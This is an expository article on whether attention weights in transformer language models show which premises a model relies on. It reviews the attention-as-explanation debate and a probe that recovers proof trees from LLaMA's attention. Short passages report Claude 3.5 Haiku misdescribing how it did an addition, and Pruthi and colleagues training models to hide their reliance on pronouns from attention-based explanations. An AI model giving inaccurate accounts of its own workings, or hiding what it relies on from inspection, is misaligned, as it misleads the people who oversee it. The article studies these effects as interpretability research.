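# Attention weights as evidence of which premises a language model uses in an inference

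## Attention, premises and proof trees

For every piece of text it processes, a transformer language model computes attention weights: numbers that divide a fixed total among that piece and the pieces before it, and so govern where the model takes information from. When a model answers a question from facts and rules in its prompt, researchers can collect these weights and try to work out which of the facts and rules the model relied on, and in what order. What they obtain is an attention-derived proof tree, a reconstruction of an inference that comes from the model's internals and not from the text it writes. How much trust such a tree deserves depends on details of the transformer that are easy to pass over, so it helps to have a very small case in view:

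> Anne is kind. If Anne is kind then Anne is calm. Bob is tall. Is Anne calm?

The first sentence, "Anne is kind", is a fact, and the second is a rule. Both are premises, meaning statements in the prompt from which the answer may follow. The proof tree has "Anne is calm" at its root. The rule is directly below the root, and "Anne is kind", which satisfies the rule's condition, is below the rule. "Bob is tall" is a distractor and is not in the tree, because it has no bearing on Anne.

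*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) defines such proofs in general. Every node is a fact or a rule. An edge from a fact to a rule means the fact helps to satisfy the rule's condition, and an edge from a rule to a fact means the fact follows from the rule, so any branch alternates between the two. The paper's datasets contain hundreds of thousands of questions in simple templated English, and each provable answer comes with its proofs, called gold proofs. Anne's case has only one, but some of the harder ProofWriter questions have more than 3,000, so a gold proof shows one way the answer follows, which may not be how a model reached it.

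### From tokens to an answer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and today's language models still use its attention mechanism. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position then has a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At any depth in the network, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added at that position.

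Each layer adds to the stream twice, first through attention, which moves information between positions, and then through a feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately. The half of the original 2017 transformer that generates text has six such layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Within a layer, several attention heads run in parallel (eight in the 2017 model), each with its own learned matrices and therefore its own pattern of weights.

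Inside one head, every position produces three vectors from its residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The query of position *i* and the key of position *j* together give a score for the pair, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The weights α are positive, and for each position *i* they sum to one. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A position that gives a token a large weight is said to "attend to" that token. Since the total is fixed, a token can gain weight merely because the other tokens scored lower, and a head must still distribute its full unit of weight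 when no token is relevant.

The sum in the formula stops at *i* because of the causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. Information therefore flows only from left to right. In Anne's prompt, nothing from the rule can reach the positions of "Anne is kind", whereas the rule's positions can take in the fact, and the final question mark can take in everything. (BERT, an older model that turns up often in this literature, has no such mask, and each of its positions can attend to all the others.)

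The weights are only half of what a head does. In the notation of Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, and leaving out constant terms, the head's output at position *i* is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position *j* as it enters the layer. The matrix $W_V$ turns it into the value vector, and $W_O$ maps the value back to the size of the residual stream, to which the model adds the result. So α settles how much comes from position *j*, and *f* settles what comes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable operations, with separate learned matrices behind them. A large α multiplied by a nearly zero $f(x_j)$ delivers nearly nothing, as Kobayashi and colleagues point out. It also matters that the formula contains $x_j$, the running vector, and not the token itself.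 After the first layer, $x_j$ may hold information about tokens other than the one that stands at position *j*.

The model makes its prediction at the last token of the prompt, the answer position, which in Anne's case is the question mark. One more matrix converts the final vector there into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts the scores into probabilities, including those of "yes" and "no". Anything the premises contribute to the answer must reach this position by some route. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore look mainly at the weights that the last token gives to earlier tokens when they recover reasoning trees from attention in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*.

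### Support, use and attention

The statement that a model "used" the rule about Anne contains at least three separate claims.

Three different claims can be made about a rule in the prompt. The first is that the rule logically supports the answer. Anybody can check this from the prompt without running a model, and the gold proof records it. The second is that the model's answer depends on the rule. Here, a model uses a premise if changing or removing the premise would change the model's answer or its probability. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic measurement for a single token, which consists of deleting it, running the model again, and subtracting the new probability of the answer from the old one. The third claim is that the answer position attends to the rule's tokens, which is a claim about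 the attention weights α in some head of some layer.

A model can answer correctly without using a rule that appears in the gold proof. Suppose the rule is that kind people are calm, and the model answers "yes" because kind people and calm people tend to appear together in its training text. It would still answer "yes" if the rule were deleted. Such guesses are common enough to distort benchmarks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JustLogic*, gave GPT-4 the questions from several reasoning datasets without the premises. On LogiQA 2.0, which draws on civil service exams, it got 52.1% right, where chance is 25%. On ProofWriter it got 37.0%, where chance is 33.3%. This near-chance score is a good reason to study attention on problems about arbitrary people with arbitrary properties.

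Removing only the rules gives a more mixed result. In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025), deleting the universal rules from 60 problems lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.33% (35 correct) to 43.33% (26 correct) when it answered directly. The model plainly depended on the rules for some problems, but average accuracy doesn't show which ones, so it can't be used to check a proof tree, which is a claim about one particular answer.

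A model's answer can also depend on a premise that gives it no logical support. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on problems similar to Anne's, with facts of the form "Alice is X" and a list of rules. Accuracy was nearly perfect on test problems sampled in the same way as the training data. It collapsed on problems from the same space that were sampled differently, falling in one pairing of training and test data from 99.9% to 53.0% for proofs only two steps deep. The architecture didn't cause the failure, because the researchers also set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved these problems perfectly. They attribute the drop to statistical features that BERT learned in training, such as the number of rules, since a statement is more likely to be provable when a problem contains more rules. If a model relies on that count,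 deleting an irrelevant rule could change its answer, and the model would then be using a rule that no proof contains.

Current models much larger than BERT still use shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found that a crude procedure, which checks whether the queried statement occurs in the paragraph and then looks for negation phrases, scores 71.8% on their benchmark without any reasoning. On the items where this procedure fails, Llama3-70B's score drops from 64.6% to 49.1%, and GPT-5.5's only from 88.8% to 83.2%. Human participants did slightly better on those items than overall, so the items don't seem to be inherently harder.

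The same shortcut works on Anne's prompt, since the words "Anne is calm" occur inside the rule. A model that only matched those words would answer "yes". It would also pass a simple removal test, because removing the rule removes the words. Changing the rule to "If Anne is rude then Anne is calm" would expose the shortcut, as the statement would no longer follow but the model would still answer "yes". Premise use is therefore a weaker property than reasoning, and what a test reveals depends on how the experimenter changes the prompt. It also depends on the answer convention. Once the rule is removed, the correct answer is "no" if unprovable statements count as false, and "unknown" if they don't. ProofWriter has versions for both conventions.

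Attention weights may not match which premises support the answer or which ones the model uses. In some head, most of the question mark's attention may go to "Bob is tall" while the transformed value vectors there are close to zero, so the premise has almost no effect through that head. Conversely, the answer may depend on "Anne is kind" although the question mark attends little to those tokens. The rule comes later in the prompt, so its positions could have taken in the fact in an early layer, and the question mark could then get both the fact and the rule from those positions. This kind of copying occurs in trained networks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer transformer that finds paths through trees. Its first layer copies one end of each edge into the position of the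 other end.

### What a proof tree from attention would have to be

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that every removal test requires another run of the model, whereas the attention weights are already computed in the run that produced the answer. This makes attention-derived proof trees appealing, because if the weights did reveal premise use, a single forward pass would show whether a model had reasoned from its premises or taken a shortcut, which is the question Hou and colleagues set out to answer.

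Asking the model to explain itself is easier still, but the explanation may be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for sums of roughly that size. When asked for its method, it described the standard school method of carrying digits.

Researchers continue to inspect attention. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) maps the heads of Qwen3-8B on a ProofWriter problem and sorts them by visible pattern, such as heads in which a token attends almost entirely to itself. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) uses attention maps to explain why GPT-2 failed a one-step problem with made-up words. Gemma-2-9B reached the right conclusion, but GPT-2 merely repeated a premise. One head in GPT-2's last layer gave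 high attention to "Every" and "is", which the paper classifies as irrelevant. This is consistent with the failure, but it covers the attention weights of only one head and doesn't show whether GPT-2 would have written anything different without "Every".

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model's output depended on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They argue that evaluations of faithfulness should not use human-provided gold labels, because these labels reflect what a model ought to do, and an explanation has to work for wrong answers as well as right ones.

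Comparing a proof tree read off attention with the gold proof is the natural way to grade it, but a match does not show that the tree describes the model accurately. If the word-matching model yielded a tree with Anne's fact below Anne's rule, the tree would match the gold proof perfectly but misdescribe the model. And when a model goes wrong, a faithful tree should differ from the gold proof, because the model's route did too.

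Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful an explanation method is for a particular model, task or range of inputs than dismiss every imperfectly faithful explanation as worthless. They expect that a determined critic can find a counterexample to any method, because every explanation simplifies.

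## The dispute over whether attention explains predictions

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote after a dispute about attention in particular. By 2019 researchers routinely highlighted the words a model attended to most and presented them as the reason for its output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice and rejected it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied the same year that the tests did not justify that conclusion. Both papers studied networks that are now obsolete, and neither dealt with proof trees, but a tree built from attention weights rests on the same assumption as the highlighting, that a model depends most on what it attends to most.

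### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace's main model reads a text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that passes over the words once in each direction and produces a vector $h_t$ for every word. A single attention layer follows, and the output depends only on the weighted sum

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

They trained versions of it to classify film reviews, tweets, news and hospital records, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and to answer questions about a passage.

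If the weights explain the output, words with large weights should also matter by other measures. Jain and Wallace used two measures. The gradient is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Across the datasets, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out. The correlations with gradients were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

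These correlations are hard to interpret. Kendall's τ gives the order of two irrelevant words the same weight as the order of the two most important ones, and Jain and Wallace concede that agreement might be strong among the top few words. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, relays the further objection that a test of agreement presupposes that one of the measures is nearly right. This objection is weaker when the question is which premises a model uses, because leave-one-out is close to the definition of premise use, so we should trust it over attention when the two disagree.

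The other experiments altered the weights and left the text and the word vectors alone. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in output. Then they searched for "adversarial" weights $\tilde\alpha$, as different as possible from the real ones $\hat\alpha$, that preserve the output:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\hat\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

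The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities. The search allowed a TVD of up to ε, which was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, it found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". Weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same output, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The main exception was hospital records that the model labelled as diabetic, where a few telling words probably determine the prediction.

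### Two gardens

The bAbI tasks are the part of this study closest to Anne's problem. They are computer-generated stories with questions, and for each question it is known which one, two or three statements support the answer. Jain and Wallace print this example from the one-statement task:

> John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden. Where is Sandra?

According to Chaszczewicz, the model attended to "garden" in Sandra's statement, and the search moved that attention to "garden" in John's, which changed the output by 0.003. A proof tree built from the altered weights would contain a premise unrelated to Sandra, even though the answer would be practically the same.

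This result is less damning than it looks, because the weighted sum makes it easy to produce. Moving an amount δ of attention from position *a* to position *b* changes the sum by δ(*h_b* − *h_a*). Both positions hold the word "garden", so their vectors probably differ little in the ways that affect the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter note in a footnote that the adversarial examples for question answering pick another occurrence of the correct word, which they find unsurprising. If John had gone to the kitchen, the same shift would presumably have pushed the model towards "kitchen".

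When two premises supply the same word, the output does not reveal which one the model used, but a proof tree has to specify it. The example therefore does not show that the model ignored Sandra's statement. A better test of premise use would change the premise so that Sandra goes to the kitchen, then check whether the answer changes to "kitchen".

Jain and Wallace's model correctly answered every bAbI question that depended on one statement, but only 48% of those that depended on two and 62% of those that depended on three. We know which statements the answers should have come from, but a model that fails about half the time can't have been using them reliably. The low correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores on the two-statement task (τ = 0.11) is therefore weak evidence about competent inference. The one-statement task provides better evidence, and the correlation there was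 still only 0.23.

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) trained models that reached accuracies between 93% and 99% on all three tasks. Randomly shuffling the attention weights lowered accuracy by 65 to 69 percentage points, compared with about 4 points on average in single-text classification. Their explanation is that in single-text classification a word's score depends only on that word's vector and fixed parameters, so attention is just a gate that lets some words through, while in question answering the score also depends on the question.

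This is compatible with the example of the two gardens, because a random shuffle will seldom land on another "garden", whereas a deliberate search will find it. But it makes the results on film reviews a poor guide to inference from premises, where relevance depends on the question. It establishes that the weights as a whole are far from arbitrary, but not that the largest weight marks the right premise.

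### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from parameters it learned together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights, separately for each text, with numbers the model might never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so there will always be many ways to weight the 179 vectors and get the same output. The existence of another explanation doesn't make the given one false.

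They then ran four tests, all on binary classification and none on question answering. In the simplest, they trained the model with equal weights for all words instead of learned attention. On two news datasets this lowered F1 (a score that combines precision and recall, here out of 100) by less than one point, so they dropped both, reasoning that attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, to see how much the weights vary from the seed alone. The weights hardly varied for short film reviews, but for records without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's divergent weights no longer looked remarkable.

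In the third test, a diagnostic model that processes each word in isolation had to use external attention weights. If the BiLSTM's weights are meaningful, they should improve this model's predictions too. In the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial model, a second BiLSTM rewarded for matching the first one's predictions with different attention weights. They also used its weights in the diagnostic model. The table gives the F1 scores.

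| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, equal weights | Diagnostic model, equal weights | Diagnostic model, BiLSTM's weights | Diagnostic model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 77.5 | 70.6 | 40.4 | 75.3 | 50.3 |
| Anemia records | 93.8 | 89.9 | 87.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 83.1 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 59.2 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 90.2 | 87.9 | 86.3 | 90.5 | 70.0 |

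The BiLSTM's weights guided the diagnostic model well on every dataset, while the adversary's guided it badly on all but the anemia records. This is decent evidence that ordinary training puts attention on informative words, but weaker evidence that the BiLSTM used those words, because a word can be informative about the label, and so help the diagnostic model, even if the BiLSTM didn't rely on it. Applied to Anne's problem, the test comes closer to measuring whether attention finds premises that support the answer than whether it finds premises the model used.

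The adversary was also more successful than the reply's title suggests. On the long film reviews, one version produced attention weights that diverged from the originals by 0.615, close to the maximum, and still had an F1 of 90.5. Wiegreffe and Pinter call Jain and Wallace's version of the effect a considerable exaggeration, because a trained adversary's predictions change more with each step away from the original weights. They still grant that alternative weights should give pause to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

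Much of the disagreement was about what an explanation is for. Jain and Wallace wanted an explanation to be faithful to how the model made its decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some definitions require only a plausible reconstruction of the decision, in which case finding a second reconstruction doesn't undermine the first. This defence doesn't work for proof trees, because a plausible tree is one that looks like a sensible proof, and the gold proof already provides that without any need to examine the model.

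Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the argument from the trained adversary also relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A faithful method would then have to give both models the same explanation. But a model that matches words and a model that applies the rule would both answer "yes" to Anne's question, so different attention weights in the two could correctly reflect a difference in how they reason.

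### Deleting attention and hiding it

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested weights closer to those a model produces. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the largest weight had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of the documents neither removal changed the decision. They then removed weights from largest to smallest until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in an order based on gradients. In ten of the 16 models that processed words in context, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals for more than half of the documents.

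Some of this reflects the task. A question about sport may signal its topic in several sentences, any one of which is enough. Anne's problem has only one proof, and the answer no longer follows if either the fact or the rule is removed, so a model that really uses both should be much easier to disturb. The effect of context is harder to attribute to the task. The flip often came very late when a recurrent network had processed the whole text before the attention layer. It came much sooner when each word's vector drew on only two neighbours on either side, and sooner still when it drew on none. Without context, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith infer that the recurrent network spreads the evidence over many positions, so an attention weight no longer corresponds to a single word.

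The strongest evidence against taking attention at face value came from Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They chose a set of words *I* that a model needs, and added a penalty to its training for attending to them:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in I} \alpha_t\Big)$$

One task was to classify biographies by gender, with labels that depended entirely on the pronouns. With the pronouns anonymised, BERT reached 72.8% accuracy. With the pronouns included, it reached 100%, and they received 80.8% of the attention on average across its heads. When BERT was trained with a penalty on attention to the pronouns, their share fell below 0.001% but accuracy was 99.9%, so the model was plainly still using them.

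Pruthi and colleagues traced how simpler models managed this. A BiLSTM copied the information from pronouns to neighbouring positions, so it still got over 99% right when they set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training. A model that couldn't copy made the pronouns' vectors longer, which offset the small weights. They also showed three graduate students the words highlighted by attention in models that sorted physicians from surgeons partly by gender. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the attention was ordinary and none when it was manipulated, yet they rated the manipulated highlighting as only slightly less trustworthy. It gave them a plausible explanation of the predictions, but not a faithful one.

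Nobody trains ordinary language models with such a penalty, so the result doesn't imply that their attention is misleading. But it does show that we can't generally infer from low attention to an input that the model doesn't use it. The models produced these attention weights themselves, unlike the weights in Jain and Wallace.

### From one attention layer to many

Most of the models in these experiments had one or two attention layers on top of a network that could already move information between words, so making the attention weights uniform often reduced performance very little. A transformer moves information between positions only through attention. If every later position gave a premise zero attention in every layer, nothing about that premise could reach the answer position. The objection that attention might be entirely dispensable is therefore much weaker for transformers.

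Jain and Wallace's substitution of weights doesn't transfer directly either. Changing the weights in an early layer changes the vectors from which later layers compute their queries and keys, so the attention weights in those layers shift too. A researcher would have to choose between letting them shift and holding them fixed, which are different experiments.

The sceptics' case is stronger for any single layer or head. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, review theoretical work in which transformers learn to recognise correctly nested brackets although the attention pattern of one layer is nearly random. In another case, uniform attention gives almost the best possible result because other parts of the network compensate. Their own analysis, of a one-layer model with several heads, shows a limit unrelated to depth. Attention weights are never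 negative, so they can't distinguish a word that favours the output from one that counts against it. A large weight on "Anne is not kind" would look the same as one on "Anne is kind".

Mixing is a more serious problem in a transformer, which repeats it in every layer. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Explain't* that by the middle layers the vector at a position has lost much of its resemblance to the original token. They also found that attention maps still looked linguistically sensible after they shuffled the token vectors or added noise to the scores. Their evidence is brief and mostly qualitative, but it agrees with what Serrano and Smith saw in recurrent networks. Attention rollout and attention flow are attempts to account for the mixing by combining the attention weights of all layers.

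Researchers also have many attention patterns to choose from. Even Llama 3.2 1B, a small model by current standards, has 16 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 512 attention patterns for one prompt. Some of them will probably resemble the gold proof whatever the model is doing, so a researcher who looks through them all and reports the closest match has shown very little. Averaging over the heads avoids this selection but can hide the few that matter.

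Finding alternative attention weights that preserve an answer, or failing to find them, does not settle whether the model used a premise, because neither result involves changing a premise. Suppose that one head gives "Anne is kind" most of its attention, and that a critic finds other weights that leave the answer at "yes". The model may still have obtained the fact through its original weights, since under the critic's weights another position might have supplied the same information, as John's garden could for Sandra's. Now suppose that nobody finds such weights, and that the attention falls exactly on the fact and the rule. The model may still have matched the words "Anne is calm" and taken nothing else from either.

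### Interventions since 2019

Researchers have largely moved from arguing over attention maps to intervening in the network. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the basic procedure, ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures what the model loses. They warn that if two heads do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, so both will look unimportant. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) still calls the faithfulness of attention weights a matter of debate, and avoids the question by replacing heads with symbolic substitutes and checking the model's behaviour. For deduction, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies important heads by their causal effect on the probability of a given reasoning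 token.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention that articles, prepositions and punctuation receive by 16% to 24% and found no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. They conclude that these tokens contribute through what their hidden states compute and not through the attention they receive. That conclusion is too strong, since in a transformer the state at one position can affect another position only through attention. The increase was also small and identical in every head, and they confirmed it only at a distance of five tokens, whereas the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Their experiment does show that a small, indiscriminate increase in attention can leave predictions unchanged.

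More selective interventions do have effects. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, varied how often two symbols occurred in a prompt and looked for the heads that made the model's answer follow the count. In Pythia-410M, removing between one and twelve heads eliminated 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect. They then tested a task in ordinary language that asks which of two states is supported by more reports. Removing eight heads selected using only the symbolic prompts lowered accuracy on this task by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets of heads matched by size and layer.

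Ablation results like these show which heads matter, but not which premise a head uses for a particular answer. The head's attention weights are still the obvious place to look for that premise, and the ablation at least gives a reason to examine that head rather than the other 511.

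## How a proof tree is recovered from attention

Hou and colleagues average all the heads in each layer, rather than choosing one, and train a simple classifier to find the gold proof tree in the averages. The code for their method, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), is public. They applied it to GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, and to LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023. LLaMA answered ProofWriter questions and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). They report that the classifier detects the tree for most examples, and infer that the models often reason through it step by step. The evidence for detection is stronger on some tasks than on others, and a classifier can't provide the kind of evidence needed to show that the models reason this way.

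### From millions of weights to one list per statement

LLaMA-7B computes about ten million attention weights for a 100-token prompt, counting those that the causal mask sets to zero. That is far too many for a simple classifier, so most of the method consists of discarding weights.

Hou and colleagues need only two steps to reduce GPT-2's attention weights. They keep only the weights from the last token to earlier tokens, then average them over the 12 heads in each layer. Each number in the list is a single token, so it ends up with 12 values, one per layer.

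In LLaMA's prompts a statement has several tokens, and so does the question. For each token of a statement, the method takes the largest weight that any token of the question gives it, and then averages these over the statement. The weights therefore no longer come strictly from the answer position, since any word of the question can supply them. The paper's printed formula is different:

$$A^{\text{cross}}_{\text{simp}}(l,h)[i] = \max_{t_{j'} \in Q}\Big(\max_{t_{i'} \in S_i} A(l,h)[i',j']\Big)$$

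Here *l* is the layer, *h* the head, *Q* the question and $S_i$ the *i*-th statement. The formula takes a maximum over the statement as well, but the text and the released code both use a mean. A footnote explains that a maximum would make it hard to tell apart statements that share many words.

The difference matters because a mean carries some information about a statement's length, and rules tend to be longer than facts. Suppose the question attends to just one word of a statement, with a weight of 0.36. The mean is 0.09 for "Anne is kind", which has four tokens if the full stop counts as one, and 0.04 for "If Anne is kind then Anne is calm", which has nine. The printed formula would give 0.36 for both.

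The last reduction removes whole layers. Hou and colleagues worked down from the top layer, switching off each layer's attention and leaving it off if accuracy barely fell. With four worked examples in the prompt (the few-shot setting), this removed 13 layers for ProofWriter and 15 for ARC. For a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on ProofWriter, it removed 18. Accuracy fell by only about 2% in each setting. This intervention on the model is useful because it tests whether the upper layers' attention matters to the answer. If LLaMA answers almost as well without attention in most of its upper layers, then most of the information it uses from the premises has reached the answer position before those layers. A tree-like pattern there would have been a poor guide to what the answer depends on.

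The other reductions lose more information. In Anne's proof, the fact leads to the rule, but the method deletes the attention weights from the rule's tokens to the fact. None of the remaining numbers measures that step directly, and a fact that influences the answer through the rule's tokens may have little effect on them. To justify the deletion, Hou and colleagues cite earlier work and compare plots of GPT-2's full attention with plots of the last token's attention. The plots look alike, but they cover only the number task, with k = 2.

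Averaging over heads hides specialisation. If one of 32 heads gives a premise a weight of 0.64 and the others give it nothing, the average is 0.02, the same as if every head had given it 0.02. Hou and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect it to matter most in shallow models with many heads. The method also ignores the value vectors, so a premise can score highly even if it contributes little to the attention output. Hou and colleagues decided against accumulating attention across layers because they showed that the first token would come to dominate the result in a deep causal model.

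### Two classifications and a baseline

What remains is a short list of numbers for each statement, 19 of them for few-shot LLaMA on ProofWriter. To get from these lists to a tree, Hou and colleagues split the problem in two:

$$P(G \mid A) = P(V \mid A)\; P(G \mid V, A)$$

*G* is the tree, *A* is the reduced attention and *V* is the set of statements in the tree. The first factor corresponds to deciding whether each statement is in the tree. In Anne's case, the fact and the rule are in the tree and "Bob is tall" is not. The second factor corresponds to finding the height of each statement in the tree. "Anne is kind" has height 0 and the rule has height 1. "Anne is calm" is left out because it is the conclusion and not a statement in the prompt. Heights are enough to rebuild these trees, which never have more than one statement at any height above 0.

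A nearest-neighbour classifier handles both problems. To label a statement, it finds the eight statements with the most similar lists of attention weights among those already labelled from the gold proofs. It then takes a vote of their labels, giving closer statements more weight. Hou and colleagues chose such a simple classifier so that it could not learn the reasoning task itself. This defence is good because the classifier never sees the words of a statement, and nobody can work out what follows from a rule using 19 averaged attention weights.

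The method labels each statement separately, so nothing ensures that the labels for one problem fit together into a tree. Quality is also measured over individual statements, using macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. One can't tell from a high score how many trees are complete, which one would want to know before trusting the tree for a particular answer.

Hou and colleagues then compare the result with what the classifier achieves on the attention of a randomly initialised model, one with the same architecture but no training. For selection, the score is

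$$S_{P1} = \frac{F_1(V \mid A) - F_1(V \mid A_{\text{rand}})}{1 - F_1(V \mid A_{\text{rand}})}$$

and the height score $S_{P2}$ has the same form. Zero means no better than the random model, and 1 (or 100, as the tables give it) means perfect. For ProofWriter problems with four statements, the F1 for selection was 79.24 with few-shot LLaMA's attention and 62.38 with random attention. The gain of 16.86 is 44.83% of the 37.62 points that were available, so the selection score is 44.83.

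The released code processes the random model differently from LLaMA. It gives the random model no worked examples, keeps all 32 layers, and averages attention over the question's tokens instead of taking the maximum. Some of the gap between the two models may therefore come from the processing rather than the weights.

### What the probe found

The number task gave the cleanest results. Its tree has the k-th smallest number as the root and the k smallest numbers as leaves. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for each k from 1 to 8, and the models answered 91% to nearly 100% of the test lists correctly. Selection scores ranged from 77 to 94, and height scores from 88 to 98. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 answered none of the lists correctly, with selection scores between 6 and 26 and height scores no higher than 21.

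When Hou and colleagues gave the classifier only the first few layers, it could already select the k smallest numbers fairly well, but it could not identify the k-th smallest among them until layer 10 of 12. On a harder version with 64 numbers, accuracy fell towards 15% as k grew to 32. The selection score stayed above 30, while the height score dropped to zero at a k of about 20. They interpret this to mean that the model uses a two-step procedure and that the second step fails first.

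For ProofWriter, the table gives the results on problems that need one rule. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 100% throughout.

| Statements in the prompt | Few-shot accuracy (%) | Few-shot selection | Few-shot height | Fine-tuned selection | Fine-tuned height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.12 | 44.83 | 93.34 | 48.14 | 96.22 |
| 8 | 92.19 | 27.39 | 83.75 | 40.09 | 96.44 |
| 12 | 90.53 | 26.23 | 77.58 | 32.70 | 93.45 |
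| 16 | 89.55 | 17.18 | 77.85 | 21.07 | 89.31 |
| 20 | 88.38 | 11.10 | 79.99 | 15.84 | 94.11 |
| 24 | 86.13 | 9.39 | 80.32 | 17.33 | 94.42 |

Hou and colleagues note that all these scores are well above zero, but this is a generous standard for selection in long prompts. If two of 24 statements are useful, a classifier that calls every statement useless has a macro F1 of about 48. Random attention gave 48.40 and few-shot LLaMA's attention gave 53.25. Unless the classifier wrongly labeled many statements useful, a score of 53.25 implies an F1 of only about 10 on the useful statements, so it must have missed most of them. Yet the model answered 86% of these questions correctly.

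The selection score reached its plateau by layer 2. A model can't have inferred much by then, but it can match words, so the probe may be detecting word matches between the question and the premises. The question shares a name with the relevant fact and a property with the relevant rule. In a longer prompt, more distractors mention the same person or property, so word matching would identify the right premises less reliably. The falling scores fit this explanation, though Hou and colleagues don't test it.

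On ARC, by contrast, few-shot LLaMA's selection score was 97.49 for trees of depth 1 and 96.49 for depth 2. The task was much easier than it sounds, which weakens what looks like the best result in the paper. The trees come from *STREET* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which included only the gold premises in the context because it wasn't a study of retrieval. In one example, three statements about the rising and setting of the sun precede the question of which event follows a daily cycle. The proof needs all three, so there are no irrelevant science facts to reject.

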